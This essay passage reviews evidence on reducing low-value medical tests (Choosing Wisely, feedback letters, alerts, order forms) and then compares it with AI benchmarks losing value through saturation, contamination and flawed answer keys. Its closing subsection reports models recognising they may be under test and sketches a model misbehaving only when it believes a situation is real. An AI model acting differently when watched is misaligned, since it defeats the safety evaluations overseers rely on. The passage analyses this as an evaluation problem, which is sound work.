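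*Perceptions of the usefulness of Choosing Wisely among general practitioners in Norway* found that doctors reported the most change in response to a recommendation to order a test only for a specific reason and only if the result will affect what happens next. This recommendation is close to the decision-value rule. Of the doctors, 64% said they had changed their practice because of the recommendation, and another 25% said they already followed it. Nobody checked these answers against the tests the doctors ordered.

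There is less evidence about conversations between doctors and patients, the campaign's main target. PNHP's *Choosing Wisely* reproduces the abstract of the American survey, in which 42% of doctors in 2014 and 46% in 2017 said it had become harder to talk to patients about avoiding a low-value service. This difference could also be due to chance.

Polls of Canadian patients were more encouraging. *Overuse of Tests and Treatments in Canada* (2022), from the country's health statistics agency, CIHI, and Choosing Wisely Canada, reports that 30% of people in 2017 said someone had recommended a test or treatment they felt was unnecessary, compared with 19% in 2022. Just over half of the 2022 group had asked their doctor why it was needed. Doctors may have been recommending fewer unnecessary tests and treatments, but the pandemic had also disrupted ordinary visits, and patients are not always good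 judges of what they need.

The campaign also gave patients five questions to ask before agreeing to a test or treatment. *Randomized Trial of the Choosing Wisely Consumer Questions* found that these questions and a video could slightly increase people's intention to share in decisions, though not on every measure or at every follow-up. The researchers wanted further studies in real clinics. All of this evidence concerns opinions and intentions, so it can't show whether conversations between doctors and patients changed.

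### Use of the listed services

Alan Rosenberg and colleagues at the insurer Anthem published the best-known early evaluation in 2015. They used claims for about 25 million people to follow seven services from the first lists for at least ten quarters, starting in 2010 or 2011, according to AuntMinnie's *Choosing Wisely drives down imaging use sometimes*. 2 Minute Medicine, a news service for doctors, gives rates for the four services whose use clearly changed. Each rate is the share of patients who received the service among those for whom it was considered low-value.

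| Service | Start | End | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans for uncomplicated headache | 14.9% | 13.4% | Down 10% |
| Heart imaging without heart disease or symptoms | 10.8% | 9.7% | Down 10% |
| HPV tests in women under 30 | 4.8% | 6.0% | Up 25% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease | 14.4% | 16.2% | Up 13% |

The use of chest X-rays before surgery, scans for low back pain and antibiotics for sinusitis did not fall significantly. Because the study included 25 million members, even a small change can be statistically significant, and 2 Minute Medicine calls the clinical effect of all these changes negligible. The study ended only a year or two after the first lists appeared, so it could have missed a slow response. It also had no comparison group, because the campaign covered the whole country.

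Low awareness would have weakened any effect. If a quarter of doctors knew about a list and ordered 20% fewer of the tests on it, while the rest changed nothing, total use would fall by only 5%. For the list alone to explain the 10% fall in headache scans, those doctors would have had to cut their scans by 40%. This seems unlikely, although some doctors may have picked up the advice from colleagues or guidelines without hearing of the campaign.

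Studies that follow use for longer can show whether a decline had already begun. *Choosing Wisely in pediatric healthcare* describes a study by Reyes and colleagues of five services at 36 American children's hospitals from 2008 to 2017. Over that period, chest X-rays fell by 32% for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, and by 21% for asthma. But use declined steadily before and after the relevant Choosing Wisely list appeared in 2013. The list may have helped sustain the decline, but there's no sign that the list started it.

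The comparison of Ontario with two American systems gives slightly better evidence of an effect, because vitamin D testing in both American systems fell below its earlier trend after the US list appeared, although T3 testing did not.

Canada's results look better, but most of the reduction was in treatments rather than tests. CIHI found that eight of 12 low-value services fell by at least 10% over four or five years ending in 2019–20. Choosing Wisely Canada's *Overuse of Tests and Treatments in Canada* (2022), which announced the same results, puts the total reduction at about 826,000 services. Prescriptions and other treatments made up 698,000 of these, and scans, X-rays and tests before surgery made up 115,000, or 14%.

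Imaging for low back pain barely changed overall, although it fell by 13% in Alberta and 11% in Nova Scotia. In 2019–20, about 181,000 patients in five provinces still had a scan or X-ray for back pain without warning signs. The Canadian analysis had no comparison group. In American Medicare over much the same period, low-value tests fell while low-value prescriptions rose. The two countries measured different services, but the contrast suggests that local conditions mattered at least as much as the campaign's lists.

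### Recommendations alone and active programmes

Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues (2021) reviewed 131 articles, published from 2012 to June 2019, on the American campaign. Some studied what happened after a society published its recommendations without further action. Others studied active interventions, in which a hospital or clinic based its own programme on the recommendations. Publication alone had the intended result in 13% of studies, compared with 65% for active interventions. Of the active interventions, 77% of those with several components succeeded, compared with 47% of those with one.

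At the University of Vermont Medical Center, doctors proposed tests the hospital could perform less often. Chernew and Wolfson report that kidney blood tests then fell by 72% among inpatients on dialysis, whose kidneys had already failed. Portable chest X-rays fell by 71% among patients on ventilators who had not just had a breathing tube inserted or undergone another procedure.

The contrast between 13% and 65% probably exaggerates the advantage of active programmes, because only 17% of the studies had a control arm. For example, a children's hospital that launched a programme against chest X-rays in 2013 would have seen X-ray use fall even if the programme did nothing.

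Hospitals may also be less likely to publish their failures than their successes. Suppose that 40% of programmes work, and that hospitals publish every success but only 36% of failures. For every 100 programmes, journals would contain 40 successes and about 22 failures, an apparent success rate of 65%. Studies of recommendations alone are less open to this bias when, like Rosenberg's, they use existing insurance claims for a whole population.

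The percentages also give only the share of studies that succeeded, not how much testing fell or whether the reduction lasted. Levinson and Leis (2022), in *Improving healthcare value*, describe the campaign's successes as modest, usually at single sites and with tests that were fairly easy to eliminate. Both receive support from the Canadian campaign, so they had no obvious reason to understate its results.

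Still, the gap is large, and it fits what doctors say about why they order tests. Most already know that some of their tests are unnecessary, so another list adds little. A programme can change the order form or show doctors how they compare with colleagues. Cliff and colleagues also found that 88% of interventions targeted only clinicians. Hospitals mostly used the recommendations to change what doctors ordered, and seldom to start the conversations with patients that the founders intended.

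### Which services the societies chose

Critics suspected that societies had protected their members' incomes. In *Choosing Wisely*, Morden, Colla and colleagues (2014) examined the lists of the first 25 participants and found that societies generally named other specialties' services. The orthopaedic surgeons listed an over-the-counter supplement, two small pieces of equipment and a rare minor procedure for knee arthritis, but no major operation. The ear, nose and throat surgeons listed three scans and two uses of antibiotics, although researchers had documented overuse of tonsil surgery for decades.

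Other societies were bolder. The gastroenterologists devoted three of their five items to endoscopy, a major source of their income, and the radiologists named five imaging tests. Wolfson, replying to Morden and colleagues, pointed to items on annual physical examinations, prostate cancer screening and proton beam therapy.

Zadro, Farey and colleagues (2019), in *Do choosing wisely recommendations about low-value care target income-generating treatments*, coded 1,293 recommendations from eight countries. They classed surgery, radiotherapy and other scheduled procedures as income-generating. Of the recommendations against treatments that a society's own members provided, 15.6% concerned income-generating treatments, compared with 40.4% of those against treatments that others provided.

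Zadro and colleagues conclude that recommendations on income-generating treatments mostly target non-members, but in their own data 79 of the 98 such recommendations applied to members. Only 47 recommendations concerned treatments provided by non-members. Of these, 40.4% were about income-generating treatments, but the coders agreed only moderately on which recommendations belonged in this group. The study suggests that societies were more willing to name an income-generating treatment when non-members provided it, but not that they spared their own members altogether.

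Ganguli and colleagues rated the American recommendations for their effect on the income of the issuing societies' members. About 64% concerned services that made no difference to members' income, 33% services that earned them money, and 2% services that lost them money. Forty-five percent of the services cost less than $200, and that share grew over time. A cheap test can still matter if it leads to further care, which the researchers judged likely for 62% of recommendations. They acknowledge that all these ratings were subjective.

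The criticism applies better to operations than to tests. A family doctor decides whether to order a scan, and so is the right person to persuade, but usually earns nothing from it because a radiologist performs it. Advice to family doctors against the scan would therefore count as having no effect on their income. Zadro and colleagues did not code tests for income, partly for this reason. They counted 23 societies that had advised against imaging for low back pain. Such imaging is common and often useless, which made it a good target, but Rosenberg found no significant fall in its use.

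Better lists alone would probably not have made the campaign succeed. In an editorial on Ganguli's study, Niloofar Latifi and colleagues also doubted that better lists would reduce low-value care, and wanted health systems to remove low-value tests from order panels or make doctors justify ordering them. The wording of the lists may also have weakened the campaign. Zadro and colleagues found that 42% of recommendations contained a qualification such as "don't routinely", which lets doctors regard their own patients as exceptions. Only 55 of the 1,210 recommendations that advised against something offered an alternative, although doctors say they find it hard to offer patients nothing.

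### What voluntary lists gained

Defenders of the campaign reply that doctors accepted its lists because no insurer had written them. Chernew and Wolfson argue that it appealed to the professional pride of doctors who might have resisted another quality scheme imposed from above. Morden and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that it avoided the fears of rationing that earlier efforts had raised. They add that insurers could use the lists to set payment rules, but that if insurers did so too aggressively, medical societies might stop listing anything important.

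It is hard to test whether doctors would have rejected the same list from an insurer. More than 80 societies joined voluntarily, and over 90% of doctors in the 2017 survey thought the campaign had value. Payers can also provoke strong opposition, as with the attempt to repeal Medicare's prior authorisation pilot within months of its launch. But Ontario's payment rule reduced vitamin D testing nearly four years before Canadian societies listed the test, so a payer can sometimes reduce testing without the profession campaigning first. Accepting a list also required little of doctors, since they could approve of it and go on ordering the tests.

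The campaign largely failed to reduce testing by publishing advice. Its defenders can fairly say that its first aim was to encourage conversation, but the purpose of those conversations was to avoid unnecessary care, and there is little evidence that the campaign changed either. It succeeded at the smaller task of getting medical societies to agree publicly on services to question. Hospitals could then start a programme without first arguing that a test was overused, though some would no doubt have acted anyway.

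In Canada, the campaign has begun to combine professional agreement with pressure from institutions. Seven national societies advised against unnecessary blood transfusions. The campaign then set benchmarks for hospitals, and the national accreditation body gave credit to participating hospitals. Levinson and Leis report that more than 220 hospitals joined, accounting for 75% of the country's red cell transfusions. Those figures measure only participation. A fair test of the programme would compare transfusion rates in these hospitals with rates in similar hospitals that did not join.

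## Randomised trials of ways to reduce low-value testing

Most studies of programmes inspired by Choosing Wisely had no control group, so randomised trials give better evidence of whether such programmes work. Researchers usually randomise whole clinics rather than individual doctors, because a doctor who receives advice may pass it on to colleagues in the same building.

Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, found 140 randomised trials published up to July 2024. They pooled 69 of them because the others reported too little data or had too few comparable trials to be combined with. The trials tested clinician education, patient education, decision support (such as alerts in the electronic record), and audit and feedback, which means measuring what doctors order and showing them the result. Many combined several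 of these methods.

### The size of the pooled effect

The best-supported method was clinician education combined with audit and feedback. Across 20 trials, it gave an odds ratio of 0.73 for low-value care, compared with no programme. If 20% of patients would otherwise get a needless test, the odds of getting one are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.73 lowers the odds to about 0.18, or 15.4% of patients. If 40% would otherwise get the test, 32.7% still do. With the programme, about five fewer patients in 100 get a needless test in the first case and seven fewer in the second, so most of the needless testing continues.

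The table uses the same calculation for each method, starting from 20%. The last column gives the researchers' rating of how trustworthy the evidence is.

| Method | Trials | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 20% becomes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician education | 11 | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.03) | 17.7% | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | 17.0% | Low |
| Clinician education and decision support | 4 | 0.77 (0.34 to 1.77) | 16.1% | Very low |
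| Clinician education and feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | 15.4% | Moderate |
| Patient education | 4 | 0.70 (0.30 to 1.66) | 14.9% | Low |
| Patient and clinician education | 10 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.83) | 13.8% | Low |
| Patient and clinician education, decision support | 3 | 0.61 (0.36 to 1.04) | 13.2% | Low |
| Patient and clinician education, feedback | 5 | 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00) | 12.5% | Low |

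Used alone, clinician education and feedback each had a small effect that chance could explain. Patient education alone appears to have a larger effect, but its four trials had a median follow-up of 24 days, and the confidence interval for its effect includes a large increase in low-value care.

The largest estimates come from combinations that include patients. This is weak evidence that adding components helps, because the intervals overlap and few trials compared one method directly with another. Complicated programmes are also harder to repeat elsewhere. Raudasoja, Falkenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research*, recommend simpler programmes for this reason, and note that the success of a teaching session may depend on who teaches it.

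Trial results also varied widely around the average. For clinician education with feedback, the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from 0.41 to 1.30. A clinic that starts at 20% could therefore end up between 9% and 25%, so it needs to measure its own results.

The effect of education with feedback also differed by type of trial. The odds ratio was 0.65 in trials that randomised clinics or other groups, and 1.00, or no effect, in trials that randomised individuals (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.15). When individuals were randomised, doctors may have shared the advice with colleagues in the control group, which would hide a benefit. But the trials that randomised groups may have exaggerated the benefit. The 2022 review found that such trials had a median of only 24 groups, and warned that false positives become more likely with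 fewer than about 30. The 2025 review gives the difference between the two kinds of trial low credibility, so the difference makes the pooled result less secure but is not a good reason to dismiss it.

The pooled result also comes mostly from trials of drug prescribing. Of the 140 trials, 75 aimed to reduce antibiotic use and 42 the use of other drugs, while only 17 targeted imaging and 15 laboratory tests. Doctors may find tests harder to give up than drugs. A doctor who withholds antibiotics from a patient with a cold is usually reassured within days by the patient's recovery, but one who skips a scan may worry for much longer about having missed a tumour.

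### Results for laboratory tests and imaging

*Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices* (Kien, Daxenbichler and colleagues, 2024) summarised 46 systematic reviews, 12 of them on tests. In the largest review of laboratory testing, which covered 109 studies, programmes reduced the number of tests by a median of 22%. The median reductions were 31% for education, 23% for audit and feedback, and 20% for changes to order forms or other routines. In a separate review of decision support in hospitals, the median reduction was 15%.

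Education ranks first in these figures, but in the randomised trials clinician education alone reduced low-value care by only about 10%. This difference is most likely because the reviews of laboratory testing included before-and-after studies. A hospital tends to start a programme when its testing is unusually high, and testing may then fall whether or not the programme works. The ranking of methods therefore deserves little weight.

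For imaging, the results were less consistent. A meta-analysis of six randomised trials on scans for low back pain found an odds ratio of 0.87, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.05. At that ratio, a scanning rate of 20% would fall to 17.9%, and chance could explain the difference. A review of CT scans in emergency departments found significant reductions in 88 of 140 comparisons, but its evidence was of very low certainty. Education significantly reduced scanning in five of 14 comparisons, decision support in 10 of 23, and changes to equipment or routines in 25 of 30. Like the success rates of Choosing Wisely programmes, these counts do not show how much testing fell.

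### Letters that compare doctors with their peers

Doctors may not know that they order more tests than their colleagues. Larkin, Sanseverino and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of emergency physicians’ self-estimates of CT scan utilization*, explain that feedback is supposed to work by correcting this misjudgement, though few studies ask doctors for their own estimate first. Feedback may also work because doctors dislike being unusual or know somebody is watching.

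The Australian government tested feedback to doctors on their scan requests in a trial reported by O'Connor, Glasziou and colleagues (2022) in *Effect of an Individualized Audit and Feedback Intervention*. The trial covered 11 kinds of scan for back, neck or joint pain and included 3,819 general practitioners who were in the top 20% of requesters both overall and for at least four of the scans. In November 2019 the country's chief medical officer wrote to 3,055 of them, and the other 764 received nothing. The letter opened with the statement that the doctor requested more scans than 80% of their peers. It also included a graph of the doctor's rate beside the typical rate, and a table for each scan.

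Over the next 12 months, doctors who received a letter requested 27.7 scans per 1,000 consultations, 9% fewer than the 30.4 requested by the other doctors. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.1 to 3.2 scans, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Reducing Overuse of Diagnostic Imaging* (2022) estimates that the letters prevented 47,318 scans in 18 months, or about 16 per doctor.

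The median rate fell from 32.4 to 27.2 among doctors who got a letter and from 31.8 to 29.4 among those who did not. Rates could have fallen without the letters because the pandemic disrupted ordinary care and because doctors chosen for an unusually high rate tend to have a more normal one later. A before-and-after study with no control group would have made the letters' effect look nearly twice as large as it was.

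Half of the doctors who got a letter received a second one after 12 months. The overall reduction was 8% averaged over the full 18 months, so the effect may have faded faster than that figure suggests. Doctors with one letter averaged 27.7 requests per 1,000 consultations over 12 months and 26.6 over 18 months, while doctors with none averaged 30.4 and 28.3. If consultations continued at a steady pace, the rate in the last six months was about 24.4 with one letter, 22.0 with two and 24.1 with none. This rough calculation suggests that the effect of a single letter had gone after a year and that a second letter restored most of it.

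### Alerts at the moment of ordering

An alert appears while a doctor is ordering a test, whereas a letter arrives months before the relevant patient does. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) tested alerts with 371 clinicians in 60 primary care practices around Chicago. Every practice received brief online education about PSA tests in men of 76 and over, urine tests without a specific reason in women of 65 and over, and overtreatment of diabetes. Half of the practices also had alerts for 18 months.

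The alerts described the harms of the test. Clinicians ordering a PSA test were also told that most of their colleagues rarely or never ordered it for men that old. The system never blocked an order, but a clinician ordering a PSA or urine test was asked to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed "No justification given".

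| Outcome per 100 eligible patients | With alerts | Education only | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA test | 32.0 to 28.5 | 28.2 to 32.4 | 8.7 fewer (7.1 to 10.2) |
| Urine test without a recorded reason | 33.7 to 24.2 | 27.3 to 24.9 | 5.5 fewer (3.6 to 7.0) |
| Overtreated diabetes | 20.0 to 16.7 | 15.9 to 15.9 | 1.4 fewer (0.03 to 2.8) |

The PSA result is the most convincing, although much of the difference comes from a rise in the practices without alerts. PSA testing of older men was rising nationally before the trial, so preventing a rise was worthwhile. A mistake in the randomisation meant that the practices with alerts were testing more men at the start. The researchers adjusted for this, but some of the measured fall could still be a return to a more typical rate.

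The urine result is harder to interpret. It measures the share of tested women whose records gave no specific reason for the test, so clinicians could lower it by recording reasons more often, without ordering fewer tests, as Persell and colleagues acknowledge. Urinalyses among all older women fell by only 1.0 per 100, so better record-keeping probably explains part of the result.

After 18 months the researchers switched the alerts off and followed the practices for another year. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that PSA testing rose again among clinicians who had lost their alerts, while the improvement in urine testing lasted. Persell said in Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Reducing Unnecessary Care With Electronic Alerts* that "the effect dissipates quickly over time". The improvement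 in urine testing may have lasted because clinicians had formed a habit of recording a reason, which takes less effort than refusing a test.

The researchers suggest either keeping the alerts on or showing them less often. The drawback of keeping them on is that clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them.

Persell and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Ho and colleagues in which alerts that only stated five Choosing Wisely recommendations, including one on PSA screening, did not significantly reduce overuse. This suggests that the demand for a reason, or the comparison with colleagues, was important in Persell's trial. But a non-randomised study in the Los Angeles veterans' system found that a plain recommendation did reduce PSA testing, and Persell's trial had no plain alert for comparison, so it cannot show whether the additions mattered. Decision support also achieved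 little in a British trial of 19 practices, *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, where the only clear difference among the secondary outcomes was that doctors recorded more advice on exercise and self-care.

### Order forms and defaults

Changing an order form doesn't require the doctor to learn or remember anything. A doctor who can tick one box for a panel of blood tests will order more tests than one who has to search for each by name. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* distinguishes a soft stop, which warns the doctor but allows the order, from a hard stop, which blocks it. The Chicago alerts were soft stops.

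The evidence for redesigned forms is less rigorous than the evidence for letters or alerts. The median reduction of 20% in laboratory tests comes from a review that mixed different kinds of study, and 36 of its 54 studies of redesigned forms found a significant reduction. The largest falls, of more than 90%, followed Parkland Hospital's removal of the stool blood test and Alberta's introduction of a form for vitamin D tests. Neither had a control group, but falls that large are unlikely to have another cause. Smaller changes to a form are less certain to work, and Kien and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on lowering the default quantity in electronic opioid prescriptions.

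Hospitals could run randomised trials of such changes at little cost. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a trial at UCLA Health of an alert against repeating an HbA1c test within 30 days. When a doctor began such an order, the record system randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups and showed the alert for only one group. The same software could show half of the doctors a new order form. Randomising doctors or wards would be better than randomising patients, since a doctor who has seen the alert once may remember it when treating the next patient.

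A new form should keep working while it is in use, because it does not rely on the doctor's memory or motivation. But there is little direct evidence on how long the effects of any method last. The median follow-up in the 140 primary care trials was 287 days, and only six of the 46 reviews in Kien's overview reported results beyond a year. Seven of the primary care trials measured both short-term and longer-term effects, which were similar in four. That is mildly encouraging, but some trials measure effects while the programme is still running, so a stable result does not always mean that the effect would continue after the programme ended.

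### Missed diagnoses and substituted tests

A programme that reduces testing could also stop tests that patients need. Only 17 of the 140 primary care trials measured appropriate care, and only 14 measured patients' health. Appropriate care stayed the same or increased in 16 of the 17, and none of the 14 found worse health. The 2022 review, which also covered hospitals, found that appropriate care fell in two of the 34 trials that reported it.

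These trials could easily have missed rare harms. Suppose that a low-value test finds one treatable disease for every 1,000 patients tested, and that a programme cuts testing from 20% to 15.4% of patients without regard to their risk. Doctors then order 460 fewer tests per 10,000 patients and miss about one case for every 22,000 patients. Hardly any trial could detect so small a difference. Whether missing that case is acceptable depends on how much harm the 1,000 tests would have done, which a trial of the test itself would have to measure.

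Persell and colleagues looked for harm more carefully than most. Among women aged 65 and over, emergency or hospital care for urinary infection or sepsis did not increase with the alerts, and the confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about seven cases per 10,000 women. Eighteen months was too short to show whether fewer PSA tests led to more advanced cancers. The diabetes alerts may have done some harm, perhaps because doctors who were told to treat less strictly occasionally went too far. Among patients who had been overtreated, about one more in 200 went on to have poorly controlled blood sugar, with a confidence interval from almost none to one in 80.

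The Australian trial could not show whether doctors had cut the low-value scans rather than the useful ones, because the payment records did not give the reason for each request. The researchers did track ankle X-rays, which the letters did not mention, in case doctors ordered them instead of ankle ultrasound.

This kind of substitution happened when an American hospital group began asking doctors why they were ordering urine tests. According to *Indication-based clinical decision support for inpatient urine testing*, orders for a urinalysis that automatically led to a bacterial culture fell immediately, but a rise in orders for a plain urinalysis offset about two-thirds of that fall. A study that counted only the tests with automatic cultures would have greatly overstated the reduction in testing. The switch could still have helped patients, because a needless culture can lead to needless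 antibiotics. Kien and colleagues report that offering emergency doctors another test instead of a CT scan reduced CT use in all four studies that tried it. Whether such a swap is an improvement depends on the new test, as it did when India banned its tuberculosis kits.

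## AI evaluations that stopped being informative

AI developers also run routine tests. An AI evaluation scores a model's responses to tasks or situations, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare many models. A benchmark score, like a blood test result, is useful only if it changes what somebody does.

Companies compare benchmark scores to choose a model, and researchers use them to track how fast AI is improving. Developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to decide what safeguards a model needs. A benchmark can fail at one of these uses and still serve another. If every leading model passes a coding test, the test can't help a company choose among them, but it may still show that a much cheaper model is worse.

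### How a benchmark loses its value

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons to retire a benchmark. One is saturation, where leading models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Another is contamination, where a model's training data includes the benchmark's questions or answers, so the model can answer from memory.

The answer key may also be wrong. San Joaquin and colleagues cite research that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and in 57% of the questions examined from its virology section. If the key were wrong on all 6.49%, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5%, and a model could score higher only by repeating the key's mistakes. Studies of a medical test's accuracy have the same weakness when the reference test is unreliable.

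Another problem with safety tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it might be in a test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in actual use.

### How saturation hides differences

Two equally good models will seldom get exactly the same score, because chance affects which tasks each one solves. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a model that solves a share p of them has a standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) of √(p(1 − p)/500), which is just under one percentage point when p is 95%. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 1.38 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.7 points, or about 14 tasks. If the models were equally good, a larger gap would occur less than 5% of the time.

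The gap needed is smaller near the top of the scale than in the middle, but the room left for improvement shrinks much faster.

| Score on 500 tasks | Gap needed | Room left below 100% | Number of such gaps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 points | 50 points | 8.1 |
| 75% | 5.4 points | 25 points | 4.7 |
| 90% | 3.7 points | 10 points | 2.7 |
| 95% | 2.7 points | 5 points | 1.9 |
| 98% | 1.7 points | 2 points | 1.2 |

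Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page for a 500-task software benchmark, listed Claude Opus 5 (97.0%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (96.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (96.2%) as the top three models on 1 September 2026. If the first and third models were equally good, a gap of at least 0.8 points would still arise about half the time. The ranking is therefore no reason to prefer any of the three, though they may still differ in programming ability.

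This calculation treats the models' results as independent, although the models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same hard ones. Comparing them task by task would be more sensitive but would still not support this ranking. On 500 tasks, the first model failed 15 and the third failed 19. If the third failed the same 15 tasks and four more, the two models would differ on only four tasks, and all four differences would favour the same model by chance one time in eight.

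Saturation has already hidden a real difference between models in cybersecurity. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines why people disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks they used were close to saturated, so the two models' scores looked similar even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which are ways to attack software through its flaws. Another cause was that some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

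### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task gives a model a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the fix. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the edit fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

Some of those tests rejected correct repairs, and some of the problem descriptions were too vague. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the result as part of OpenAI's framework for tracking dangerous abilities. Software engineering was a key part of how OpenAI judged whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously. Scores on the benchmark soon also became standard in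 announcements of new models.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to flaws in the models or in the benchmark. It had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

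They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task's tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or of the original human repairs, sometimes word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to do this. OpenAI reported evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but did not estimate how much this raises scores.

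The later scores suggest that the effect is considerable. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. Yet Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized the fixes or become good at guessing what the hidden tests required. The audit may also have been too harsh, since OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which means some may have been solvable. Under any of these explanations, the rise from 80.9% to 97.0% is not a good measure of progress in programming.

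A test can also be too lenient. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). They reviewed changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected many of them. The sample covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, but METR found that its pass rate was representative of the full set. A company that wants to know whether a model's code is usable needs maintainers' reviews more than automated test results.

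OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, urged other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

Others were slower to give up SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI was still ranking models on it, including one of OpenAI's, more than six months after OpenAI's statement, but has since archived it as saturated. Epoch AI still publishes results for it under the label "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors, well below the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit, which left 362 tasks unexamined.

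Scores are also hard to compare because testers run different numbers of tasks. According to its notes, Epoch AI runs 484 because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used 489 for an earlier model. Leaving out 16 tasks could in theory shift a score by 3.2 points, more than the gap needed to separate two models at 95%, though Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller. But when it upgraded the software through which models work on the tasks, the same models scored significantly higher.

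This abandonment was quick compared with the decline in cervical screening of older women, which took 16 years to halve. One benchmark cannot show how long others stay in use after they saturate, and there are reasons to expect many to last longer. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to drop a benchmark on which their models look good, and that changing benchmarks breaks the continuity of rankings. Creators may also defend a benchmark to protect their reputations. These reasons are argued rather than measured, and OpenAI did the opposite with a benchmark it had helped to create, but they resemble the reasons that medical specialties defend contradicted practices.

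### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, in early 2025, when the best model scored 8% on it. They later revised the exam into a smaller version.

A smaller exam can still separate models if their scores leave enough room for improvement. Two models scoring around 68% on a 1,000-question exam must differ by about 4.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That gap is wider than the one SWE-bench Verified requires at 95%, but there is room for nearly eight such gaps between 68% and 100%. An exam with twice as many questions would need a gap of only 2.9 points, so removing questions makes small differences harder to detect. Removing them is still worthwhile if they were bad, since adding more questions doesn't correct a wrong answer key.

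Revising a benchmark may keep it informative only temporarily, though. SWE-bench Verified was a smaller, more carefully checked version of an older benchmark, and its creator abandoned it after a year and a half.

### Models that consider whether they are under test

Safety evaluations can become uninformative long before any score nears its maximum. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

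The 96% figure is high, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and neither the thought nor the belief necessarily changes what the model does. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour. Tools read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

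Even this does not show whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change, so readers can't tell how far to discount its safety results.

The discount could be very large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, the evaluation will record misbehaviour in 0.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real cases, it will misbehave in 8% of those, which is 20 times the recorded rate. But if suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, the evaluation is accurate even at 96%. The share of runs with evaluation awareness is therefore a poor guide to a test's value until somebody also measures how that awareness affects behaviour.

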